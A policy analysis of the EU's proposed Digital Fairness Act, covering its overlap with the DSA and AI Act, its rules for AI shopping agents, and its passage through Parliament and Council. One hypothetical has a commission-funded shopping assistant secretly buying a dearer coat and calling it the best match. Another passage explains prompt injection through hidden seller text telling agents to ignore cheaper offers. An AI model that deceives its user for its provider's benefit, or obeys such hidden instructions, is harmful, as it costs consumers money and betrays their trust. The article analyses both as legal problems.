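The DSA can already reach addictive features on the largest platforms, including features shown to adults. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the DSA, citing its infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and video recommendation system. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission believed a constant supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

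The Commission has since expanded the case. In July it objected that TikTok had failed to keep children's accounts private from adults, according to Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026). On 6 November, five days before proposing the DFA, it added a preliminary finding on the "rabbit hole effect". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone watches one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends. This can harm people's mental health if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission was particularly concerned about minors and vulnerable adults.

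All these findings are preliminary, so TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

The Commission's findings on addictive design and rabbit holes rely on the DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, not on the ban in Article 25. Those duties can cover a feature that deceives nobody. They can also lead to bigger changes than the DFA would require. In February the Commission suggested that TikTok change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scrolling over time and introducing effective breaks. It considered the app's existing screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. Article 17 of the DFA would let TikTok keep infinite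 scrolling on for adults as long as they could turn it off.

TikTok could use this difference in its defence. The DSA requires measures against systemic risks to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and TikTok could argue that the EU's own legislators considered an off switch enough. The Commission would have a good answer, because the DFA is meant to give way to the DSA and an off switch that few people use does little to reduce risk. The DFA could strengthen that answer by stating that compliance with Article 17 does not satisfy the DSA.

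The case also shows the DSA's limits. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A video app with ten million users could copy TikTok's feed without having to assess its systemic risks. The DFA would give that app's adult users a right to an off switch, which they don't have now. Enforcement is slow even against TikTok. The Commission opened the case in February 2024 and had not reached a final decision on the app's design by mid-November 2026, when Dittmer called for clear, binding design rules in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026). Dittmer works for Amnesty International, whose research had documented similar rabbit holes.

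### The charge of duplication

The technology association CCIA Europe renewed its objection on the day the Commission published the proposal. It argued that the DFA adds requirements on dark patterns, addictive design and personalised advertising, areas that the DSA, the GDPR and the Consumer Rights Directive already cover (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). It wanted the EU to enforce those laws first, and noted that the Commission had promised only a week earlier to focus on implementing existing rules.

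Supporters of the DFA reply that the DSA does not apply to most traders. Busch said in the expert statements that the proposal deals with exactly the subjects that the DSA and the AI Act do not regulate, such as influencer marketing and virtual currencies in games. His first impression was that the new rules fit well into the existing framework.

On dark patterns, the supporters have the better argument. Article 25 of the DSA does not apply to ordinary web shops, and even on platforms it excludes most selling practices. In the 2023 sweep, authorities found dark patterns at 148 retailers, and the DSA would not have helped with most of them. CCIA could more fairly complain about duplication within the DFA, because a false stock notice would breach both the rule on misleading actions and the new rule on interfaces.

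The charge is also weak when applied to advertising, since platforms bound by the DSA's bans would be exempt from Article 12. For other traders, the article would go further than the GDPR, which allows companies to use sensitive data if people explicitly consent. Article 12, as the blog describes it, would apply even with that consent.

Busch's reply is too sweeping on addictive design, which the DSA already covers on the largest platforms. If both proposals became law, a very large video platform would have to design its feed to satisfy the DSA's rules on systemic risks, the KIDS Act's rules for minors and unverified users, and the DFA's off switch for adults. The overlap is partly justified, because the KIDS Act and the DFA would set definite minimum requirements while the DSA lets the Commission demand more where the risk is greater. But a company could reasonably ask for a single Commission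 guideline explaining how to comply with all three.

CCIA has a stronger case when it calls the result an "enforcement maze". Depending on the user and the complaint, the same feed could interest the Commission, a Digital Services Coordinator, a consumer authority and a data protection authority. The rules on which law takes precedence would reduce conflicting decisions, but someone would first have to work out which law applied. According to Galissaire, Article 34(7) of the KIDS Act acknowledges the problem by calling on the authorities to coordinate.

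The association also warned that the definition of vulnerable consumers could force services to monitor people for signs of addiction or financial distress, contrary to the GDPR's principle of collecting no more data than necessary. The proposal partly addresses this concern by specifying that its rules on advertising and pricing do not require traders to process extra personal data. A similar sentence in the general rule on vulnerability would address the rest.

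CCIA fears that the proposed ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice would catch reminders to review privacy settings or turn on multi-factor authentication, which protects accounts with a second proof of identity. The DSA mentions repeated requests too, but only as a practice on which the Commission may issue guidelines. A blacklist entry would apply whether or not the reminder harmed anyone. An exception for genuine security and privacy reminders would solve this without letting shops nag customers to buy insurance.

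## How the proposal fits with the AI Act and treats AI agents

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also bans manipulation, but only by AI systems and only where it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The DFA would apply a lower threshold to traders. The AI Act also has no specific rules on software that shops for people, and the DFA would introduce the first.

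### Two tests for manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. These conditions closely follow the UCPD's definition of material distortion, but the AI Act adds a requirement of significant harm. Article 5(1)(b), which bans systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities, has the same harm requirement.

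| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | DFA, Article 10(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | AI systems | Any online interface |
| Conduct | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Design likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour |
| Harm | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely | None required |

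Suppose a web shop uses AI to choose which customers see a false "only five left" notice, and one of them pays €20 more for a coat than she would have elsewhere. The notice would be unfair under the DFA, as it is under the UCPD. The AI Act would probably not apply, because €20 is not a significant loss. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, list the severity, scale and duration of the harm and the vulnerability of the people affected as relevant factors.

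The AI Act is more useful against the lender from an earlier section, whose advertisements for expensive credit target people short of money and would escape Article 12 of the DFA. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act could prohibit these advertisements if the lender used AI to exploit a person's economic situation and the loan was likely to push that person into serious debt. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example of predatory financial products aimed at people in poor areas. The Commission dropped a wider advertising ban, and the AI Act fills that gap only in the worst cases.

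The AI Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act can apply to the same conduct. Article 2(9) of the AI Act preserves EU consumer protection law, and recital 29 describes the AI Act's bans as complementary to the UCPD. Unlike Article 25(2) of the Digital Services Act, the AI Act does not exclude practices that consumer law covers. An authority would not have to decide which law takes precedence, although the limits on double punishment would still apply.

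Under the European Commission's proposal, the reference to the UCPD in recital 29 of the AI Act would become a reference to the DFA. Article 2(9) names no particular consumer law, so it would cover the DFA in any case. Under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A company that breached one of the DFA's new rules could no longer rely on this, but an authority would still have to prove significant harm under the AI Act.

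### Chatbots and access to a person

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to someone much like the UCPD's average consumer. It would apply to a shop's chatbot that introduces itself as "Emma from customer service".

The DFA would also ensure access to human customer service, Xinhua reports. Customers could ask for a person when a chatbot cannot solve their problem, for example if a courier delivered a parcel to the wrong address and the chatbot kept offering a returns label. Since June 2026, EU law has given customers a similar right when they buy financial services at a distance. How useful the wider right is would depend on how quickly someone answers.

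#### AI features that encourage compulsive use

The off-switch rule in Article 17 of the DFA also covers certain AI interactions that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes.

An off switch suits some AI features better than others. A companion app, which offers conversation with an artificial friend, could let users turn off unprompted messages. If the chatbot pleads with users to stay whenever they say goodbye, what the switch should do is less clear, since the pleading is part of the conversation. Article 10(1) might be a better basis for a case, because such emotional pressure could be a manipulative design that the company must remove for everyone.

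Article 50 of the AI Act would do little here, because users of a companion app usually know they are talking to a machine. Article 5(1)(a) could apply if the app used manipulative techniques and was likely to cause serious psychological harm. The DFA would not require proof of such harm, so a consumer authority could act earlier.

### What the DFA would require of shopping agents

An AI agent can search for a product, compare offers and pay for one with little or no further instruction. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. Busch wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The Commission's impact assessment cites his work on agents, and he considers Articles 26 and 27 the most innovative part of the proposal, according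 to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

The law firm William Fry explains these articles in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Article 3 would define an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without needing human intervention. A system would meet the definition even if its user approved every purchase.

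Dolejš notes that the definition could include simpler tools that follow fixed rules, because it does not depend on the AI Act's term "AI system". A printer that orders ink when the cartridge is nearly empty might fall under the DFA but not the AI Act. This is sensible because an unwanted order costs the customer the same whether or not AI placed it.

The duties in Article 26 would fall on the trader that offers the agent to consumers. That trader could be a retailer with its own assistant or a company whose agent buys from many shops. When consumers first use the agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

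- They approve every contract the agent proposes.
- They approve only certain contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
- They let the agent conclude contracts without approval.

The trader would have to provide clear tools for adjusting the agent and confirm the consumer's choice on a durable medium, such as an email. Consumers could change the setting at any time. Before each request for approval, the agent would have to show key information, including the price and the seller's identity. Article 26 would not apply to financial services.

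These rules move much of the protection from the moment of purchase to when the consumer sets up the agent. Busch had suggested such a shift, but also thought the law might need "circuit-breakers", such as a fresh confirmation for purchases above a certain value. Article 26 leaves it to the consumer to set such a limit. Someone who chose full autonomy to reorder washing powder could find that the agent had also bought a €2,000 sofa. A default price limit that the consumer could remove would prevent this with little inconvenience.

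### A shopping assistant that favours sellers who pay

Suppose a company offers a free shopping assistant and earns commission from some sellers. A user who has chosen full autonomy asks it to buy the best winter coat for under €200. The best match costs €140 from a seller that pays no commission. Another seller offers a similar coat for €170 and pays 10% commission. The assistant buys the second coat and describes it as the best match. The user pays €30 more than the best match would have cost, and the company earns €17 in commission.

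#### Under the AI Act

The assistant is an AI system, and describing the coat as the best match while hiding the commission may be a deceptive technique. But the user made no decision after giving the instruction, so an authority would struggle to show that the description distorted one. It would also struggle to show that €30 was a significant harm.

If a million users each lost €30, the authority could point to the €30 million total, since Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a group and the guidelines treat scale as relevant. This argument might succeed, but relying on it would be risky because each loss is no larger than what people often lose by not comparing prices.

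Article 50 would not help, because the user already knows the assistant is an AI and the article does not require companies to disclose commissions. The AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems would not apply either, because the law does not list ordinary shopping as a high-risk use.

#### Under the DFA

Under Article 26(4)(b) of the DFA, an agent whose provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, would have to disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation. According to Legal 500, both requirements would apply whatever setting the consumer had chosen. The company in the example did neither, and since any breach of the DFA's Chapter III would be unfair in itself, an authority would not need to prove that the user lost money or would have decided differently.

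An assistant could comply with the rule without putting the user's interests first, so the law firm is too generous in calling it a duty of loyalty. The assistant could write, "This seller pays us 10%. Buy the coat for €170?" without mentioning the €140 coat. If it called the more expensive coat the best match, it could be misleading the user under the ordinary rules, but an authority would have to prove that separately. Busch had suggested combining disclosure with "loyalty by design" obligations, which could require the assistant to choose the better offer.

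Frequent confirmations might also lose their effect, because someone who buys groceries through a commission-funded assistant could see the same notice every week and soon approve it without reading. A subscription-funded assistant could buy without interruption, so the rule would give companies a reason to charge users instead of sellers. People who cannot afford a subscription would get more prompts, but they would at least know who was paying for their assistant.

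Article 26 would probably not apply if the assistant could not conclude contracts and only recommended coats for the user to buy herself. However, the blacklist has banned undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results since 2022, and the DFA would keep that ban. Busch also thinks the UCPD's duty to explain how a service ranks products probably extends to recommendations by agents. The new rule therefore matters most when the assistant does the buying and the user never sees a ranking.

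It would matter less for loans because of the exclusion for financial services. If the assistant steered a heavily indebted user into an expensive loan to earn a commission, authorities could use the DFA's general tests, and Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act would be a more realistic option than in the coat example.

### When a seller misleads the agent

A seller can also mislead an honest assistant. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to an AI in material it reads. A seller could, for example, put white text on a white page telling agents to ignore cheaper offers. Busch also mentions images altered in ways that people cannot see but that change how software classifies them. A shopper looking at such a page would see nothing false.

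The UCPD is hard to apply to hidden text that a seller writes to influence AI agents, because its tests concern a human consumer's transactional decision. If the user approves the purchase after reading the agent's summary, the hidden text has at least influenced a human decision. If the agent buys on its own, the user's last decision was to set up the agent, perhaps months before the seller wrote the text.

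A court could treat an AI agent's choice as the user's own. According to Legal 500, the proposal assumes that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. Legal 500 compares this with an August 2026 US appeals court ruling in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. The court held, on the evidence before it, that the user directing the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems for the purposes of a US computer fraud law.

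Even then, the court would need a standard for judging the deception. The average consumer is a poor standard for software that can read hundreds of reviews in seconds but may follow an instruction no person would see. Authorities could test common agents on the page, but other agents, or new versions of the same one, might respond differently.

With the false "only five left" notice, an authority could instead find it hard to prove any distortion, because an agent may be less likely than a person to rush to buy when stock looks low. But if the user has told the agent to buy before the coat sells out, a false figure in the shop's data could trigger an immediate purchase. Busch considers it plausible but unproven that agents will resist tricks designed for people, and notes that research on whether AI models share human biases is inconclusive.

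The blacklist could avoid some of these difficulties because it requires no proof of an effect on anyone. Dolejš reports that the ten banned interface designs include creating an impression of scarcity. That entry could apply to a false stock figure in a data feed if the DFA defined "online interface" as broadly as the Digital Services Act, whose definition includes any software. However, hidden instructions to agents may not match any entry, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes Article 10(1) as prohibiting designs likely to deceive "consumers".

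In July 2026, Busch listed the lack of protection for agents among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law. Parliament and the Council could close this gap by stating that deceiving or manipulating a consumer's agent counts as deceiving or manipulating the consumer. Sibony and colleagues also listed AI agents among the subjects that needed closer study after the proposal came out.

#### Buttons that agents never see

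Other consumer rules were written for people looking at a screen. The Consumer Rights Directive requires buyers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, usually by clicking a button. If the shop does not set up this step properly, the consumer is not bound by the contract. Busch says it is unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement. Many agents will also exchange data directly with shops' systems, with no button to click. Until the law settles the question, a shop that sells to an agent risks being unable to enforce the contract.

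In the long term, Busch proposes "compliance by protocol", which means building information duties and consent into the technical standards that agents and shops use to communicate. He would wait until it is clearer which standards will prevail. Article 27 of the DFA would take a smaller step by easing information duties where both sides use automated systems. The legislators should be careful about how much information they let sellers leave out, because an agent can read all of the long disclosures that people tend to ignore and pick out the condition that matters to its user.

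### When the agent makes a mistake

An agent can also make mistakes without anyone steering it. For example, it might buy a coat for €300 when the user has set a limit of €200. According to the proposal's recitals, consumers do not waive their rights by using an agent, even a fully autonomous one. The user could therefore normally return the coat within 14 days, as with other online purchases. The right to withdraw does not cover flights or hotel rooms, so the user could not rely on it if the agent booked one for the wrong date.

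The user would then have to recover the money from the seller, the agent's provider or the bank. The seller could argue that it received a valid order and did nothing wrong. A claim against the agent's provider would be more natural, since its software ignored the limit, and EU rules on defective digital services might support one. The bank might have to refund an unauthorised payment, but could reply that the user had authorised the agent to pay.

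Busch found that existing consumer law offers little specific guidance on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the provider and the seller. The confirmation rules in Article 26 would make some mistakes less likely and could supply useful evidence. For example, the email recording the €200 limit would show that the agent had exceeded it. But rules on who must approve a purchase do not establish who pays when the agent ignores them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, covers software but not purely financial losses such as this one.

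A clear rule would make the provider responsible when its agent exceeds the user's instructions, and let the provider recover its losses from a seller that had caused the error. The provider, unlike the user, can test the software and insure against its mistakes. Providers would probably pass some of the cost on to users, but users can bear a small price increase more easily than an unexpected €300 bill.

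### Application dates and enforcers

The AI Act applies in stages, and the EU changed some of the dates through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) described the package as finalised in August.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
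| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, Article 50(2), for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the law, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as machinery and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

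The postponements hardly affect the shopping assistant, because the provisions most relevant to it already apply. The DFA's rules on agents may not apply until 2030. Until then, authorities would have to pursue hidden commissions mainly under the UCPD.

Different authorities would enforce the AI Act and the DFA. National market surveillance authorities generally enforce Articles 5 and 50 of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a role that the Digital Omnibus strengthened. Under the DFA, national consumer authorities would handle most cases, and the Commission could take the largest ones.

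A company that breaches the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the AI Act faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for a breach of Article 50. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Under the DFA, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of turnover. Breaches of the manipulation ban carry the highest maximum fine, but they are also the hardest to prove.

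If an AI company offered the assistant funded by commissions across Europe and ran it on its own model, the Commission could be responsible for enforcing both laws. Its consumer officials would need to show that the company took payments without disclosing them and asking for confirmation. They could do this using contracts and purchase records. The AI Office would have to prove deception, a distorted decision and significant harm. In the coat example, the consumer officials should therefore lead, and the AI Office should help them understand how the assistant ranked the offers.

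## The route through Parliament and Council

Parliament and the Council can still change any part of the DFA or reject it. The proposal follows the ordinary legislative procedure, under which neither institution can pass a law without the other. The "COD" in its file number, 2026/0356 (COD), stands for "codecision", the procedure's older name.

### The procedure and its votes

National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity. The period starts once the Commission has sent them the text in every official language, and the Commission does not count the days from 20 December to 10 January. The period for the DFA therefore cannot end before late January 2027.

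Each national parliament has two votes. Finland's single chamber holds both, while Germany's Bundestag and Bundesrat have one each. If the objections reach 18 of the 54 votes, the Commission must review its proposal but can keep it. National parliaments have reached the threshold only three times. The Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike in 2012, but it went ahead with a European public prosecutor and with new rules on workers posted abroad.

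A fourth case looks unlikely because the UCPD already regulates most of the same ground at EU level. Most complaints about the DFA concern its cost, which is a matter of proportionality and does not count towards the threshold. Parliaments check each proposal in the package separately, and the new CPC Regulation is more open to challenge because it would give the Commission enforcement work that national authorities do now.

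In the European Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts its report, and the other political groups choose their own negotiators. The committee votes on amendments and can then decide to open negotiations on the basis of the result. A tenth of all MEPs can demand that the full Parliament vote on that decision first. The treaty also requires Parliament and the Council to consult the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, but they need not follow its advice. That committee had planned an opinion on the DFA before the Commission published the proposal.

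Meanwhile, officials from the 27 governments go through the text article by article in a Council working party. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency chairs the meetings and drafts compromises. Ministers then agree on the Council's negotiating position, called a "general approach".

Parliament, the Council and the Commission next negotiate a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. If they reach a deal, Parliament and the Council each approve it, and most EU laws pass this way at first reading. Otherwise the proposal goes to a second reading, in which Parliament and the Council each have three months to act and can extend that by one month. If they still disagree, the last resort is conciliation.

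| Step | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| National parliaments force a review on subsidiarity grounds | 18 of 54 |
| Parliament adopts its first-reading position | Majority of votes cast |
| Council adopts its position or the final law | 15 of 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population |
| States block a law by population | At least four states, with more than 35% of the population |
| Council amends the proposal against the Commission's wishes | All 27 states |
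| Parliament rejects or amends the Council's text at second reading | 361 of 720 MEPs |

Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population, but they could not block the DFA in the Council without a fourth state. Any thirteen states could block it, whatever their size, because only 14 would be left to support it and it needs 15. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

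The unanimity rule gives the Commission influence over the outcome. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal, and the Court of Justice held in 2015 that it may do so when amendments would defeat the proposal's purpose. If Parliament and the Council tried to turn the DFA back into a directive, for example, the Commission could argue that this would remove the basis for its enforcement powers.

### Where the file stood in early December 2026

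Parliament's consumer protection committee, IMCO, discussed the DFA on 9 November, two days before the Commission adopted it, and is the obvious choice to lead on the file. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, will negotiate for the Greens, according to Ströbele Romero. The day after the proposal was published, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog noted that neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position.

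Internal market and industry ministers met on 3 December. The Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) lists debates on industrial policy, public procurement, a single market roadmap and better regulation, but none on the DFA. The proposal was only three weeks old, so the lack of a debate is weak evidence of how interested governments were in it.

Ministers last issued a joint statement on the subject on 26 February 2026, before the Commission had published its proposal. Their conclusions welcomed the plan to propose a DFA and called for stronger enforcement across borders, as Agence Europe reported in *EU27 call on Commission to strengthen consumer protection against misleading online practices* (2026). Supporting the idea of a law does not commit their governments to 6% fines or to letting the Commission add to a blacklist.

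Germany's vote will count most in the Council because the country has nearly 19% of the EU's population. An advisory commission of its economics ministry has recommended opposing the DFA. If Germany abstained, supporters would need states with about four-fifths of the remaining population. But to block the law, Germany would need at least three partners that together have more than 16% of the EU's population.

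Ireland's presidency of the Council ends on 31 December 2026, so Ireland has had only seven weeks to begin work on the text. Lithuania takes over for the first half of 2027 and Greece for the second. Italy holds the presidency in 2028, followed by Latvia, and Luxembourg holds it in 2029, followed by the Netherlands, each for six months.

### Off switch or off by default

Politicians are most clearly split over Article 17, which would leave users to turn off addictive features themselves. Katarina Barley, a German Social Democrat, wants these features off by default and objects to shifting the responsibility onto users, Ströbele Romero reports. Van Sparrentak told IMCO on 9 November that the off switch would become a new "stupid cookie banner", because people would have to accept or refuse a set of features whenever they opened a site or app. She warned of a "historic mistake" and pointed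 out that technology companies had asked for exactly this approach.

Henna Virkkunen defended the off switch when she presented the proposal. Asked why adults should not get the same protection the KIDS Act would give children, she accepted that addictive design can harm adults too, but said many adults like these features, such as streaks that encourage people to exercise or learn a language. The switch would have to be "very visible". The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that Michael McGrath also promised consumers "more choice and control", and quotes critics accusing the Commission of choosing to "bow to the tech bros".

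An off switch could be a small button beside the video that people could ignore, so it need not produce banners. Switching features off by default could produce just as many prompts, because a service that earns money from viewing time would ask people to turn autoplay back on, perhaps every week. The DFA's blacklist would limit this by banning repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Under either rule, legislators could avoid most of the prompts by requiring apps to follow a single setting on the user's phone.

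Virkkunen's example works well for streaks in a language app, which help users who have decided to practise every day. It works less well for endless scrolling, because someone who sat down to watch one video has made no such plan. Parliament and the Council could have streaks on by default and endless scrolling off, and let users change either setting.

Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital rights group EDRi, argues that people's enjoyment of a service has little bearing on whether companies should keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended. She also fears that after a bad compromise, users would tire of confusing controls, companies would blame Brussels, and someone would then propose weakening the rules in the name of simplification.

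The Social Democrats and the Greens, who support the stricter default, together hold fewer than 200 of Parliament's 720 seats. Even with every vote from the liberal Renew group and the Left, they would fall about 50 short of a majority of all MEPs. They would therefore probably need votes from part of the centre-right EPP, and then a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

BEUC, the federation of consumer organisations, has taken a milder line than EDRi. Its *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published the day before the proposal, supported the plan and expected it to bring "clearer guardrails". The Socialists and Democrats call the law "a necessary step" in their position paper *The digital fairness act*. Both groups could still press for amendments, but their positions make it unlikely that the Commission will face united criticism from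 the consumer side.

### Protection for minors or for everyone

EDRi also objects that several of the DFA's bans would protect only minors. Domínguez de Olazábal told Ströbele Romero that the EU should ban practices for everyone if they harm everyone, and add special protection for children only where necessary. She said the Commission had published criticism of TikTok's recommendation system a few days earlier, but similar practices elsewhere in the digital economy lacked equally clear rules.

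Her other concern is age checks. A rule that applies only to minors gives companies a reason to find out who is a minor, and EDRi is wary of age verification. The articles on advertising and pricing would not require traders to collect extra data about age, but a company that must switch off a game's virtual currency for minors would still have to tell them apart from adults.

A Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a "lawful business model". That view explains why the proposal does not include a general ban, but it leaves open which practices are harmful enough to prohibit for adults.

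The sides are far apart on loot boxes. The proposal would ban traders from selling them to minors and let adults switch them off, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). EDRi reasons that a loot box that exploits a 17-year-old probably exploits a 19-year-old in the same way. The British games association Ukie thinks even a ban for minors goes too far, because "blanket restrictions" take decisions away from parents.

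Ukie's objection applies to the loot box ban, which leaves parents no say, but not to the rule on virtual currencies, whose use a parent could approve. Legislators could meet the objection by extending parental approval to loot boxes, but parents would then have to decide on a purchase without knowing what it contains.

### Games and virtual currencies

The games industry reacted more strongly than any other. Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation (EGDF) called the restrictions "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" and warned they would mean "game over for the European games industry", Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reported on the day of the proposal. Both associations share the aim of protecting consumers but want an urgent reassessment. They say age ratings, parental controls and spending tools already work and the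 DFA would undermine them.

#### The euro price of a virtual hat

Ilkka Paananen, the chief executive of the Finnish studio Supercell, objects to the duty to show what virtual items cost in real money. He considers any euro figure "a guess" because players buy the same currency at different prices, through bundles and special offers.

The difficulty is real but manageable, because the studio knows what each player has paid. Take the hat that costs 60 gems, and suppose a player has bought 100 gems for €4.99 and another 1,000 for €39.99:

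€44.98 ÷ 1,100 gems × 60 gems = about €2.45

This figure is an average, and it would be less meaningful for a player who had also earned gems by playing. But the player would learn far more from it than from "60 gems", and the proposal allows an estimated value.

Paananen also says that about 95% of Supercell's monthly players pay nothing, and that making it harder for the rest to pay would leave "fewer free games for everyone". Showing paying players a price in euros would reduce Supercell's income only if some of them then spent less, which would probably mean they had been spending more than they realised. The parental approval rule could have a different effect, since some parents would never respond to the request.

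Supercell and King, another large mobile studio, have a direct interest in the outcome. In September, national consumer authorities named both in a coordinated action over how they sell in-game currencies. The industry can cite that action as evidence that authorities can tackle the problem under existing law. But with a clear duty, authorities would not have to build the same case against one studio after another.

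#### Age ratings as a test of audience

The industry has a better case on age ratings. Paananen and others say the proposal treats any game rated below PEGI 18 as aimed at children. PEGI, the European rating system for games, describes which ages a game's content suits, not who plays it. A crossword game can get the lowest rating because it contains nothing unsuitable, even if most of its players are pensioners.

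Brian Baglow, in The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026), calls this a trap. He thinks studios would have to remove ordinary commercial features for everyone or lock under-18s out of games that suit them. A studio that knew its players' ages could avoid that choice by restricting only minors, but it would need the age checks that EDRi dislikes. Looking at who plays the game and how the studio advertises it would be more accurate, although a small studio may lack reliable player data.

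King's president, Todd Green, says companies "will struggle to determine" whether in-game currency, optional purchases or progression mechanics fall within the scope. He says Europe has more than 1,000 mobile studios, many of them small. Baglow makes a similar point about the terms "pay-to-win" and "pay-to-progress". A studio that sells an item that saves players ten hours of repetitive play needs to know before release whether that counts as selling progress. Tighter definitions would help such studios without weakening the ban on clear cases.

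Baglow is more self-critical than the trade associations. He blames "a handful of aggressive live-ops operators" for creating artificial obstacles and exploiting psychological triggers. These companies update their games constantly to keep players spending. He thinks lawmakers step in when there is a visible gap between an industry's best and worst practices. He expects Parliament to debate both the PEGI test and the rules on virtual currencies.

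### Retailers and the charge of red tape

Retailers complain that public discussion has focused on games, influencers and social media, although much of the DFA would apply to ordinary shops. In a joint statement that EUbusiness published on 12 November, EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe said the DFA would "overburden retailers" and contradict the Commission's promise to simplify EU law. Alexis Waravka of Independent Retail Europe expects that it would mostly add costs for "trustworthy retailers".

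In *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) also stresses that the DFA is "not just a regulation for Big Tech". It accepts that consumers deserve protection from manipulation and that replacing a directive with a regulation may reduce legal uncertainty. It therefore disagrees with the Commission more about the new duties than about the legal form.

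The burden would vary widely among shops. A clothing shop that sells coats at fixed prices, without subscriptions, influencers or profiling, would mainly have to check its website against the ban on deceptive designs. A shop with a loyalty app that rewards daily visits and offers personalised discounts would have to check several more articles. Guidance and ready-made compliant checkout software would be better than exempting small firms altogether, which would help the first shop very little and free the second from rules aimed at practices like its own.

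The retailers also want changes to the EU's rules on advertising discounts, which the Commission left out of its proposal. Under Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive, a shop that advertises a discount must state its lowest price during at least the previous 30 days. If it sold a coat for €100 one weekend, then raised the price to €120, it cannot advertise a reduction to €100 two weeks later. The retailers say these rules fragment the single market and discourage genuine offers. But the rules also stop shops from briefly raising a price in order to advertise a cut, so consumer organisations will probably oppose weakening them.

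Retailers also regard the DFA's own rules on price comparisons as "highly restrictive". They may find allies on this among governments that want the package to do more to simplify the law.

### New bans by delegated act

The Commission's power to add to the blacklist of designs is likely to be disputed too, because traders would have to follow a list that could change without a new law.

Governments have a particular reason to examine the power to add designs to the blacklist by delegated act. Under Article 290 TFEU, the Council needs a qualified majority to object to a delegated act, and Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 votes. States with 40% of the EU's population could therefore block the DFA itself, but they could not stop the Commission from adding to the blacklist later.

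Parliament and the Council could keep the power but control it more closely. EU laws often grant such powers for five years and renew them automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A duty to publish evidence and consult national experts before each new entry would also give traders some warning.

### How long it could take

The treaty sets no time limit for the first reading, so earlier laws are the best guide to timing. The table shows how long four comparable laws took from the Commission's proposal to signing, and counts the same time from 11 November 2026. It then adds about a month for publication and entry into force, and the 12 months in Article 40. The dates in the last two columns are estimates.

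| Earlier law | Proposed | Signed | Interval | DFA signed at the same pace | DFA applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Modernisation Directive | 11 April 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 19.5 months | June 2028 | July 2029 |
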